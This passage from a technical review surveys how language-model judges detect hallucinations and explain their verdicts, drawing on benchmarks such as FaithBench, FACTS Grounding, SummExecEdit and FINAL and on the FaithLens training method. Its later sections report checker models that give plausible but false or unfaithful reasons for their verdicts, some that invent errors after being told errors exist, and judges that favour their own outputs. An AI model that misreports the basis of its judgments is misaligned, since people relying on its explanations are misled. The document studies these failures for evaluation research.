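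Small edits to a judge's prompt can greatly change which answers it flags. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared the original prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 labelled answers for the second version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Their published precision and recall imply that, with GPT-5 as the judge, the edit raised the share of hallucinated answers caught from 28% to 68%, but also raised the share of faithful answers wrongly flagged from 7% to 27%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same edit lowered the share of hallucinated answers caught from 34% to 10%. Anyone who changes the judge model therefore needs to test the prompt again.

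A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. When Vectara repeated a published test of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with the same prompt template, precision and recall were nearly reversed for both models. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime but did not confirm this.

Some instructions reduce false alarms with little loss in the detection of real errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak varied what they showed to a judge, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, without changing the model. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per faithful answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point. In a separate experiment on 166 answers, stating what counted as an error removed an average of 3.59 false complaints per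 faithful answer. The totals are high partly because the researchers pooled the complaints from three runs of the judge.

Other judges return a rating, often from 1 to 5, so the user can adjust the threshold for flagging an output. But the rating may reflect general quality as well as support from the source. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted single errors into news summaries and examined the ratings from two small judges, Themis and Prometheus. In these September 2026 results, Themis typically gave a 2 to a summary with a swapped name. It typically gave a 3 to one with a wrong number or date, but also to one with a spelling mistake, so any threshold that caught the wrong number would also flag the misspelling.

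### Reasoning, examples and outside knowledge

Written reasoning can influence a language model's verdict only if it comes first, because the model writes its answer in order and can use later reasoning only to justify the verdict it has already given.

Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict has not consistently helped. In the FACTS Grounding test, the prompt that asked for a single verdict on the whole answer ended with an instruction to think step by step, but it detected the fewest hallucinations of the four prompts in the table. The sentence-by-sentence prompts put each label before its reason and detected more. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the order.

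Tamber and colleagues (2025) compared the strict sentence-by-sentence prompt with one that has the model reason before giving its verdict. Averaged over four sets of summaries, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 76.6% with the strict prompt and 77.4% with the reasoning prompt. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 75.3% for the 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5, but fell from 74.4% to 73.2% for Llama 3.3. The order of the fields probably matters less for models such as o3-mini, which reason before they answer whatever the format.

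Reasoning may even make a judge rely less on the source. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHSumBench, a test that separates true additions from false ones. The researchers took correct summaries of news articles and attached a short description to a name. In one example, the article mentions Belfast without describing it. One altered summary calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but absent from the article, and another calls it "a city in America", which is false. Both are hallucinations when the article is the only permitted evidence.

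The test has 1,336 summaries, almost evenly split among those with true additions, false additions and no additions. The judge must sort them into these classes, using the article to check for support and its own knowledge to check for truth. In March 2025, GPT-4o reached an F1 of only 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The true additions were the main difficulty, and GPT-4o misclassified more of them as faithful when the prompt included "Think step by step".

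Qi and colleagues then examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors from these step-by-step runs. In 19, the judge missed the hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added description came from the article. In nine, it called a true addition false, and in two, its verdict did not match its reasoning. The sample is small and comes from the prompt that did worst on true additions. Every addition is also a descriptive phrase after a name, so the test does not show how often a judge would miss a model's natural errors for the same reasons.

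Outside knowledge can also cause false alarms. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge short answers without any source. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They attribute the increase to the model answering the question itself and then comparing the given answer with its own. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

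Adding labelled examples to the prompt can clarify the task, but the benefit depends on the model. On FHSumBench, three examples about other articles raised the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.33 to 0.37, while GPT-4o's changed from 0.461 to 0.455. Examples about the same article are far more useful.

### FaithJudge

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed for ranking language models, shows the judge how people marked other responses to the same source. The prompt contains:

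1. The source document.
2. Several earlier responses to it, written by different language models.
3. The annotations on those responses: each unsupported span, the relevant part of the source and a label for the kind of hallucination.
4. The new response, which the judge has to classify.

For the Harlow report, one annotated response might say that drug A "proved effective", with a note that the difference from the placebo was not significant. This would help the judge detect the same problem in "because of the drug", despite the different wording.

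Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each with ten annotated summaries from different language models. For each summary to be judged, they gave the judge the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this method in 2025 with that of the strict FACTS Grounding prompt, which contains no annotated summaries.

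| Judge | No annotated summaries | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |

HHEM-2.1, the best of the trained detectors compared, reached 66.7% when it checked the summaries claim by claim. Without annotations, the judges used in FaithJudge did little better than this detector or worse, so FaithJudge's advantage came from the annotations. Llama 3.1 gained nothing from them, so a judge also has to be capable of using the annotations. With more annotated summaries, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms.

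FaithJudge's gain was smaller on RAGTruth than on FaithBench, whose deliberately hard cases left more room for improvement than usual. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth from 81.6% to 85.4% for question answering, from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries and from 75.1% to 85.1% for texts written from structured data.

The 84.0% also leaves out the most debatable cases. Tamber and colleagues excluded from the main test the cases that FaithBench's annotators had labelled "benign" (additions that are true but absent from the article) or "questionable" (unclear). When they counted both as hallucinations, FaithJudge scored 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without annotated summaries. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 benign summaries, so the annotations did not fix the weakness found with FHSumBench.

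FaithJudge's main limit is that people must first annotate several responses to every source. Someone who wants to check a summary of a new document has no such annotations, and making them would take longer than checking the summary by hand. The method suits leaderboards, which give the same documents to each new model, but the annotated responses come from older models, and newer models may make different mistakes.

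Vectara's original leaderboard avoids this work by using HHEM to check each model's summaries of a fixed set of mostly short articles, with a median length of 217 words. To test how reliable such rankings are, Tamber and colleagues compared them with a ranking of ten models based on all the human annotations in FaithBench. Vectara's leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the opposite order to the human-based ranking, while FaithJudge did so for only six.

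Vectara has since introduced a larger and harder set of articles. According to DEV.co, the leaderboard, last updated in May 2026, now applies a newer detector, HHEM-2.3, to more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. The comparison of rankings predates these changes.

### FACTS Grounding and the use of several judges

FACTS Grounding contains 1,719 tasks, about half of which are private. Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average), a request written by a person and an instruction to answer only from the document. Several judges check every answer. If *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 when judge *j* finds answer *i* fully supported and 0 when it does not, a model's initial score over *N* answers and *J* judges is

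*score* = (1/*J*) Σⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ

This score averages the judges' pass rates instead of taking a vote on each answer, so it ranks models but doesn't determine whether an answer passes when the judges disagree.

A model could earn a high score with answers that contain almost no information. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the answer that it "faced challenges" is faithful to the source but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer that fails counts as inaccurate. In the January 2025 version, an answer failed only if all the judges agreed, and counting these answers as inaccurate lowered the final scores by 1% to 5%.

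That version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The December 2025 version uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google DeepMind uses several judges because a model tends to favour text that it wrote itself, which is called self-preference. This matters on a leaderboard where the judges are among the models being ranked. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

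That figure does not prove favouritism, because a model's own answers might be better. Tamber and colleagues found no clear sign of favouritism when they had three models judge their own and each other's answers with FaithJudge. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 31 of its own responses and 29 of o3-mini's as hallucinated, while both other judges ranked Gemini first.

The judges differed much more in strictness. In the same set of o3-mini responses, Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 hallucinations and Llama 4 Maverick counted 94. In the January 2025 FACTS results, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 71% of the public answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, and GPT-4o passed 50%. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge, and rates from different judges are not comparable.

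Averaging reduces the influence of any one judge but does not remove it. Because the judges come only from Google and OpenAI, any preference they have for models from their own family would help those two companies. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding ranking with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. A preference of about 3%, reduced by averaging with a second judge, would explain only a small part of the 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

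Averaging also cannot correct mistakes that the judges share. On the 320 labelled answers, Cheng and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of about 65% for each of the current judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 17% of the faithful ones. GPT-5 caught 68% and wrongly flagged 27%. People accepted 79% of all the answers, compared with 77% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5, so the average of the two judges' pass rates would understate the true rate by about eight points. Such errors matter less for a ranking if they affect all models equally, but they can still mislead a user who acts on single verdicts.

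When the task calls for a single verdict, several judges can vote on it. Tamber and colleagues took the majority verdict of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all using FaithJudge prompts. Compared with the best single judge, the vote had a balanced accuracy 0.7 to 3.1 points higher on three test sets and 1.6 points lower on a fourth. In another test, o3-mini scored 84.0% on FaithBench alone, but 80.2% in a vote with three weaker judges. Voting seems worthwhile if the judges are about equally good and the user can pay for several checks.

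### What happens when the judge sees the wrong evidence

The comparisons above mostly assume that the judge receives the correct source. In practice, a system might give the judge the answer with no source, with a different document, or with a model answer that someone has already approved.

A judge that does not see the source can miss an error even in a fluent and careful answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, someone asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home and was told that the supplied passages did not give enough information. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to a price range per square foot in the first passage.

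Using a stronger model as the judge did not make up for leaving out the source document. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 human-labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it (October 2026). The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but all three were within two points of each other when given the source.

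A reference summary is a poor substitute for the source. On a set of news summaries, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 76.9% with the article and 55.2% with only a correct, human-written summary of it. Given both, it scored 61.8%, and the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. This is probably because two good summaries can select different facts. A summary that mentioned only the number of Harlow patients would not support a correct sentence about the placebo. The experiment used one judge and one data set, and a language model matched the errors the judge reported to those people had marked. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

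Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong document by replacing the source with one of the same length that belonged to a different answer in the same kind of task. The judge then made 20.9 false complaints per faithful answer, compared with 12.4 when it saw no source and 7.5 when it saw the correct one. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the correct one did much less damage, lowering the share of errors found by two to five percentage points.

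The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors when given only the three sentences of the correct source closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. With the selected sentences, it wrongly flagged 3.73 errors per faithful answer, up from 3.36. Selecting sentences reduces the text the judge has to process, but, like chunking, it could leave out a sentence elsewhere in the document that contradicts the claim.

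On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Selecting evidence in advance did not solve the problem, and the score fell from 69.2% to 68.0%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use the source at that length, but they did not vary length separately from other properties of the material. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was no longer new in October 2026, so a current model might do better.

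Kumar and colleagues derived their predictions from a general theory of control systems and recorded them before running the tests. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the numerical standard they had set. This casts more doubt on the theory than on the measurements, particularly the LLM-AggreFact comparison, which relied directly on human labels.

### Inside two judges

All these experiments look only at the judge's inputs and outputs. Vasava and Jiang examined the internal workings of two judges, Themis (based on Llama 3) and Prometheus (based on Mistral), to find out how an error in a summary changes the rating. Both models have 7 to 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, which process the text one after another.

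They made pairs of summaries that were the same except for one inserted error. They then ran the judge on the flawed summary, but replaced its internal values at one place with those from the clean summary. If *X* is a measure of the judge's output, such as its expected rating, the effect of the replacement is

*effect* = (*X*_patched − *X*_flawed) / (*X*_clean − *X*_flawed)

An effect of 1 means the replacement fully restored the rating behaviour for the clean summary, and 0 means it changed nothing. A large effect shows that information about the error passes through that place.

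The first few layers register the changed word. Up to about layer 15, the model uses attention, which relates words to each other, to compare the changed word with other text and carry the result to the end of the prompt. The later layers convert this result into a rating, which becomes readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Attention in the middle layers concentrates on a swapped name or number, which fits the idea that the judge looks up the fact in the article, but it spreads to the neighbouring words when the error is a wrong preposition.

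Special training seems to have refined this process rather than created it. The ordinary Llama 3 model already carried information about errors along a similar route, but its rating became readable two layers later than in Themis and changed for only about 39% of the pairs. In Themis, the early layers contributed much less directly to the rating, so comparison and scoring were more clearly separated.

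These findings suggest that the two judges respond at least partly to the error itself, not only to the general style of a summary. But Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the inserted error changed the rating, so their account does not explain why a judge fails to detect an error.

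## Inspecting the explanation a checker gives

Vasava and Jiang had to alter a judge's internal values to find out what its ratings were based on. It is much easier to ask the evaluator model for an explanation and check whether it is correct. This usually takes less time than comparing the whole output with the whole source, because a good explanation points the reader to the few words that matter.

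The request is normally part of the prompt. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* (2026), for example, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to return a reason for each verdict and the hallucinated span, or "none" if they found no hallucination. A useful reason names the faulty statement in the output and the conflicting passage in the source. A person or a second model then checks three things:

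1. The output really makes the statement.
2. The source really contains the passage.
3. Read in context, the passage contradicts the statement or fails to support it.

A program can do the first two checks if the explanation quotes both texts exactly, but the third requires judgment. An unsupported addition is harder to confirm because there is no conflicting passage to quote. A reader can check "The source does not mention the health ministry" against the three sentences of the Harlow report in seconds, but would need much longer with a fifty-page report.

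### A right verdict with a wrong reason

Suppose a checker returns this for the Harlow summary:

> Hallucinated. The summary says that the trial had 120 patients, but the source does not mention 120 patients.

The checker's verdict is right, since the summary contains three hallucinations, but its reason is wrong, since two groups of 60 make 120. The answer still counts as fully correct under balanced accuracy and the other measures that score only the verdict.

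An editor who trusted the explanation would delete a correct figure and leave all three errors in place. If the editor saw that the figure was correct, they might dismiss the flag as a false alarm and pass the summary. The checker would probably also flag a faithful summary that gave the same total.

### How often early models explained errors correctly

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, introduced the SummEdits benchmark and had human annotators grade more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen language models. The explanations concerned sentences about news articles, and each sentence contained an inserted error, such as a wrong date, name, number or pronoun. The annotators did not know which model had written each explanation. The table applies their five grades to invented explanations of the Harlow summary.

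| Grade | Explanation that would earn it |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct | "Dr Mensah led the trial only until June, so 'leads' is wrong." |
| Partially correct | The same, followed by "and the source does not mention 120 patients." |
| Incorrect | "The source does not mention 120 patients." |
| Unrelated | "The summary leaves out the placebo result." |
| No explanation | "Hallucinated." |

Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard explained the error correctly in more than half the cases. Nine of the sixteen models explained it correctly in less than 10% of cases.

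More accurate verdicts did not always come with better explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than Claude 1.3's, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations. Laban and colleagues describe such a model as "right for the wrong reasons".

The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the open model MPT-7B-Chat explained a similar share of errors correctly (24% and 21%). When text-davinci-003 failed, it often gave no explanation, whereas MPT-7B-Chat was more likely to give a plausible but false one. A missing explanation is less harmful because it doesn't mislead the reader.

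In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) compared models' explanations of errors with explanations that professional linguists had already written. The errors were real ones from model-written summaries of interviews and council meetings. For each of six models, three of the researchers compared the two explanations for 20 sentences that both the model and a linguist had flagged. GPT-4's explanations matched the linguists' in 80% of cases, and the other models' did in 40% to 60%.

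With only 20 explanations per model, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. But judging a model's explanation by whether it matches a human's seems fair for this material, because when two linguists flagged the same sentence, their explanations were equivalent more than 95% of the time. A model that gave a different explanation had therefore probably not found a second valid fault.

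Tang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation could make verdicts less stable. They ran each prompt three times and measured agreement between the runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the interviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo's kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.44 when the prompt asked for an explanation, while GPT-4's barely changed (0.96 and 0.95).

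Asking for a separate explanation harms the performance of later models less. Si and colleagues tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.2, with prompts that did and did not ask for one. Average macro-F1 changed by no more than one point for ten of the models and fell by 2.2 points for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Scoring detection and explanation together

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, built a larger test in which every error comes with a reference explanation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus a document and a correct summary, and asked the model to choose a short piece of the summary, write a replacement that made the summary wrong, and explain the error. After removing simple edits that changed a date or number or swapped in an antonym, they had 2,121 flawed summaries from ten fields, which they combined with 2,120 faithful ones.

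The checker has to detect the error and explain it. GPT-4o then compares its explanation with the reference and gives 1 for a correct explanation, 0.5 for a partially correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If *d*ᵢ is 1 when the checker flags flawed summary *i* and 0 when it does not, and *e*ᵢ is the grade of its explanation, the joint score over the *N* flawed summaries is

*joint score* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

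A model therefore scores zero both for an error it misses and for one it explains wrongly. The table shows six of the models, including some added in a 2025 revision. For the last column, the researchers told each model that the summary contained an error and asked only for the explanation.

| Model | Share of errors detected | Explanation score, detected errors | Joint score | Explanation score when told of an error |
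|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score of all the models tested. It flagged 67% of the flawed summaries, but a reader who accepted a flag only if its explanation held up would keep roughly 49%. (The figure is approximate because of the half marks.)

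An explanation score means little unless we know what share of the errors it covers. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to explain errors best, with a score of 0.89, but that score covers only the errors it detected, which were fewer than half and probably the easiest to explain. When it had to explain every error, its score fell to 0.65, below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71.

Llama 3.1 had the opposite problem. It flagged most summaries, including many faithful ones, so it caught 87% of the errors but only 54% of its verdicts on the whole test were right. Its low explanation score shows that it often flagged a summary without finding the error.

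Thorat and colleagues also sorted 350 explanations that people had graded as wrong or only partially correct:

- 45.4% pointed to an unrelated part of the summary or document, as in the complaint about 120 patients.
- 28.9% identified the real error but added irrelevant complaints.
- 15.4% objected to something the summary left out.
- 10.3% were vague or incomplete.

The explanations in the second group are still useful because the real error is among the problems they list. Explanations that point to an unrelated part of the text are the most misleading, and this was also the most common fault.

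### Using a second model to check the explanation

Reading every explanation takes time, so a developer may want a second model to do it. Thorat and colleagues tested this by grading about 1,200 explanations themselves and comparing their grades with those of four language models. GPT-4o's grades came closest to theirs, but its performance depended on its input.

| What GPT-4o saw besides the explanation | Correlation with human grades |
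|---|---|
| The document and the flawed summary | 0.60 |
| The original correct summary and the flawed one | 0.82 |
| Both summaries and the reference explanation | 0.80 |
| The reference explanation only | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o was given the original summary or the reference explanation, its input showed what the error was, and it only had to decide whether the explanation being checked described that error. When it was given the document and the flawed summary, it had to find the error itself, a task the first model may have just failed. Ordinary use is like this second case, because anyone with a reference explanation would already know about the error. The correlation of 0.83 therefore supports using GPT-4o to score a benchmark, but 0.60 better indicates how well it would have checked explanations of new texts.

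A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake. Thorat and colleagues noticed that different models tended to make similar errors when explaining the same summary, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

### Describing every error in free text

SummExecEdit puts one error in each flawed summary, but real outputs can contain several. For these, the checker can describe each error separately, and a grader can then match the descriptions to a human-written list of the errors.

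In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue that free text can express errors that a marked span cannot. One of their examples is a summary that describes Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as "both 39 years old", although the source gives Armstrong's age as 38. Marking those words doesn't show whose age is wrong, but a sentence can. In the Harlow summary, marking "because of the drug" locates an error but doesn't show that patients on the placebo improved almost as much.

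Their benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 news summaries with 2,131 human-checked descriptions of errors. GPT-4o pairs each of the checker's descriptions with any human-checked description of the same error. Precision is the share of the checker's descriptions that have a match, and recall is the share of the human-checked descriptions that have one.

For the Harlow summary, the human list would contain the unsupported cause, Dr Mensah's role and the ministry's funding. Suppose the checker lists the 120 patients, Dr Mensah's role and the ministry's funding. Two of its three descriptions match the human list, and it finds two of the three errors, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

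That is close to the best result on the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.67, with precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.67, when it reasoned before listing the errors. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) scored 0.56 to 0.59 with the same kind of prompt. Errors in GPT-4o's matching are unlikely to explain such low scores, because on 140 summaries that people also matched by hand, 95% of its pairs were correct and it found 92% of the human pairs.

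Asking a model to describe errors can also improve its verdict. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. One asked for a yes or no on whether the whole summary was hallucinated. The other asked for a list of every error, and they counted the summary as hallucinated if the list had at least one entry. The list prompt gave a higher F1, perhaps because listing errors forces a more thorough check. With the yes-or-no prompt, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinated summaries.

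The team then examined 100 false complaints from each model. The most common kinds were complaints about facts that a reader could deduce from the source, such as "120 patients", and complaints about omissions. The complaints about omissions are more surprising, because the prompt limited the models to checking the claims in the summary.

They also examined 150 missed errors from each model. The largest group were additions that were true but absent from the source. To test whether GPT-4o missed these because they were true, people replaced the true details with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London. GPT-4o then detected 88.1% of the false details. Since the position and kind of detail stayed the same, this is good evidence that GPT-4o had accepted the originals because they matched what it learned in training.

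### What newer models have changed

Most of the explanations graded in these tests came from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models chose the better of two answers to a request, so the results apply only indirectly to checking a text against its source.

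Human experts had made the same choices and written down why. GPT-5 split their comments into separate reasons. Each tested model then listed five reasons before giving its verdict, and another model matched the five to the human reasons, using each reason no more than once. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the tested model also gave.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and both models chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3's rationale cited the other answer's failure to keep to the limit and to include the product's name. o3-mini's rationale cited the better answer's emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. o3 matched three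 of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini matched none.

Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way. The strongest models therefore gave better reasons than cheaper ones with equally good verdicts, but even the strongest had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. A model could give a valid reason that the experts did not mention, and the limit of five reasons may have left out others, so this score does not mean that 60% of the models' reasons were false.

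Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate models' explanations of their verdicts on claims checked against a source. GPT-4o's explanations scored 84.1 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's scored 94.4. This suggests that newer models write clearer and more detailed explanations, but GPT-4.1 rated readability, helpfulness and informativeness, not whether the stated reasons were true. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better explanations and give true reasons more often.

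### Training a model to explain its verdicts

A small detector can also learn to write explanations. FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter detector that Si and colleagues built from Llama 3.1, writes a chain of reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then its verdict. Its training used explanations in two stages.

In the first stage, the developers took existing examples of documents and claims with known labels, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reasoning, explanation and verdict for each one. They discarded every example with a wrong verdict. They then tested whether the explanation made the correct label more probable to the Llama model that they were about to train. If *D* is the document, *c* the claim, *r* the reasoning, *e* the explanation and *y* the correct label, they kept an example only if

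PPL(*y* | *D*, *c*, *r*, *e*) < PPL(*y* | *D*, *c*, *r*)

PPL is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a one-token label, it is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to that label. For example, the correct label for the claim that drug A caused the fall in pain is "No". If the model assigns "No" a probability of 0.80 after reading the document, claim and reasoning, the perplexity is 1.25. If adding the explanation "pain fell almost as much with the placebo" raises the probability to 0.95, the perplexity falls to about 1.05 and the example stays. This test removed 4,363 of the 21,296 examples with correct verdicts. A further filter for variety left 11,929.

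The second stage used reinforcement learning. For each claim, FaithLens made seven attempts, and a weaker reader judged the claim with the help of each explanation. The reader was the original Llama 3.1 model without any special training. The reward for an explanation was

*R*_exp = 1 if *M*_weak(*D*, *c*, *e*) = *y*, and 0 otherwise

where *M*_weak is the weaker reader's verdict. The total reward for an attempt was

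*R* = *R*_pred + *R*_exp + *R*_format

where *R*_pred is 1 for a correct verdict by FaithLens and *R*_format is 1 for an answer in the required format.

The reader has to be weak for this to work. When the developers used DeepSeek-V3.2 instead, the explanations got worse, probably because a strong reader can reach the right verdict despite a bad explanation. The table shows this and other variations. The explanation score is GPT-4.1's average rating, and the verdict score is the average macro-F1 over twelve data sets.

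| Version | Verdict score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the perplexity test for explanations | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without any reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| With a strong reader for the reward | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 before training | 56.3 | 71.9 |

The perplexity test and the explanation reward each raised the explanation score by about six or seven points but the verdict score by less than one. They evidently improved the model's explanations more than its ability to detect hallucinations.

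Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples, ten from each data set, and the majority decided each comparison.

| Quality | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

FaithLens's explanations were clearly more informative and helpful than GPT-4o's, though slightly harder to read. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of the comparison.

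GPT-4.1's scores cover only explanations of correct verdicts, so they don't measure the quality of the explanations a user would see when FaithLens was wrong. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may be the most harmful kind. GPT-4.1 was also never asked whether the stated reason was true. It was told that the verdict was correct and asked to rate the three qualities in the table above.

The training has a similar gap. Suppose the claim is the whole Harlow summary and the explanation is that the source does not mention 120 patients. The weaker reader might well accept this and answer "No". Because that label is correct, the explanation would earn the full reward even though its reason is wrong. An explanation that just asserted that the claim was unsupported might also earn the reward. The perplexity test has the same weakness, because it too measures whether an explanation leads to the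 right label.

Wang and colleagues trained their judges with a stricter reward. They scored how well the model's reasons matched human ones, then multiplied that score by 1 if the verdict was correct or 0 if it was wrong, so a correct verdict with no matching reason received no reward. This raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it. However, people must first write reasons for the training examples, a step FaithLens does not need.

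In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained another 8-billion-parameter model to detect and explain hallucinations. For most of the training data that came with a source, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the known label. GPT-4o then rated the trained model's explanations for clarity and factuality. The factuality rating covered whether the explanation itself contained hallucinations or contradictions.

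Each scale went up to 3. HuDEx scored higher than the larger Llama model on clarity in two of three tests, but lower on factuality in two of three. On FaithDial, a set of dialogues based on supplied information, the two models were almost equal on clarity (2.42 and 2.45), but HuDEx scored only 2.22 on factuality to Llama's 2.59. A model can evidently learn to explain clearly without learning to be equally accurate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HuDEx relies on its own knowledge when the source material is insufficient, and that its explanations may then contain hallucinations.

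### When the explanation is not the cause of the verdict

An explanation may be true and still have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), a study of small models solving mathematical problems, rates explanations separately for plausibility and for how well they reflect the model's computation. It treats explanations that are highly plausible but reflect the computation poorly as the most dangerous. A person comparing an explanation with the source can check whether the stated reason is correct, but not whether it led the model to its verdict.

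FaithLens provides some evidence that the explanation a checker gives may not reflect what led to its verdict. Si and colleagues repeated the first stage of training with different parts of the examples. The verdict score was 82.6 with both the reasoning and the explanations, 81.2 with only the reasoning, and 75.8 with only the explanations. The reasoning evidently contributed more to correct verdicts than the short explanation meant for the user. Showing users the reasoning instead would not be a simple solution, because it scored only 75.5 when GPT-4.1 graded it as an explanation, and written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its verdict.

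Models can also give reasons simply because they are asked for them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told models that a summary definitely contained errors and asked them to list the errors. With this hint, GPT-4o found slightly more of the real errors in the same flawed summaries (55% instead of 51%), but the share of its reported errors that were real fell from 77% to 70%. It apparently reported some of the extra errors because it had been told that errors existed.

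An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the checker reached its verdict. An editor who reads that Dr Mensah led the trial only until June can confirm this in the source and correct the summary. But a developer who uses explanations to predict how a checker will treat other documents needs to know the real cause of the verdict.

A developer can test whether the reason a checker gives is what caused its verdict. Suppose the only error in a version of the Harlow summary is "leads", but the checker flags the summary and gives the 120 patients as the reason. The developer can replace "120 patients" with "two groups of 60 patients" and run the check again. If the verdict changes to "faithful", the total probably did cause the flag, and the original verdict was right by luck. If the verdict stays the same, something else was probably enough to cause it.

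### Errors that have no explanation

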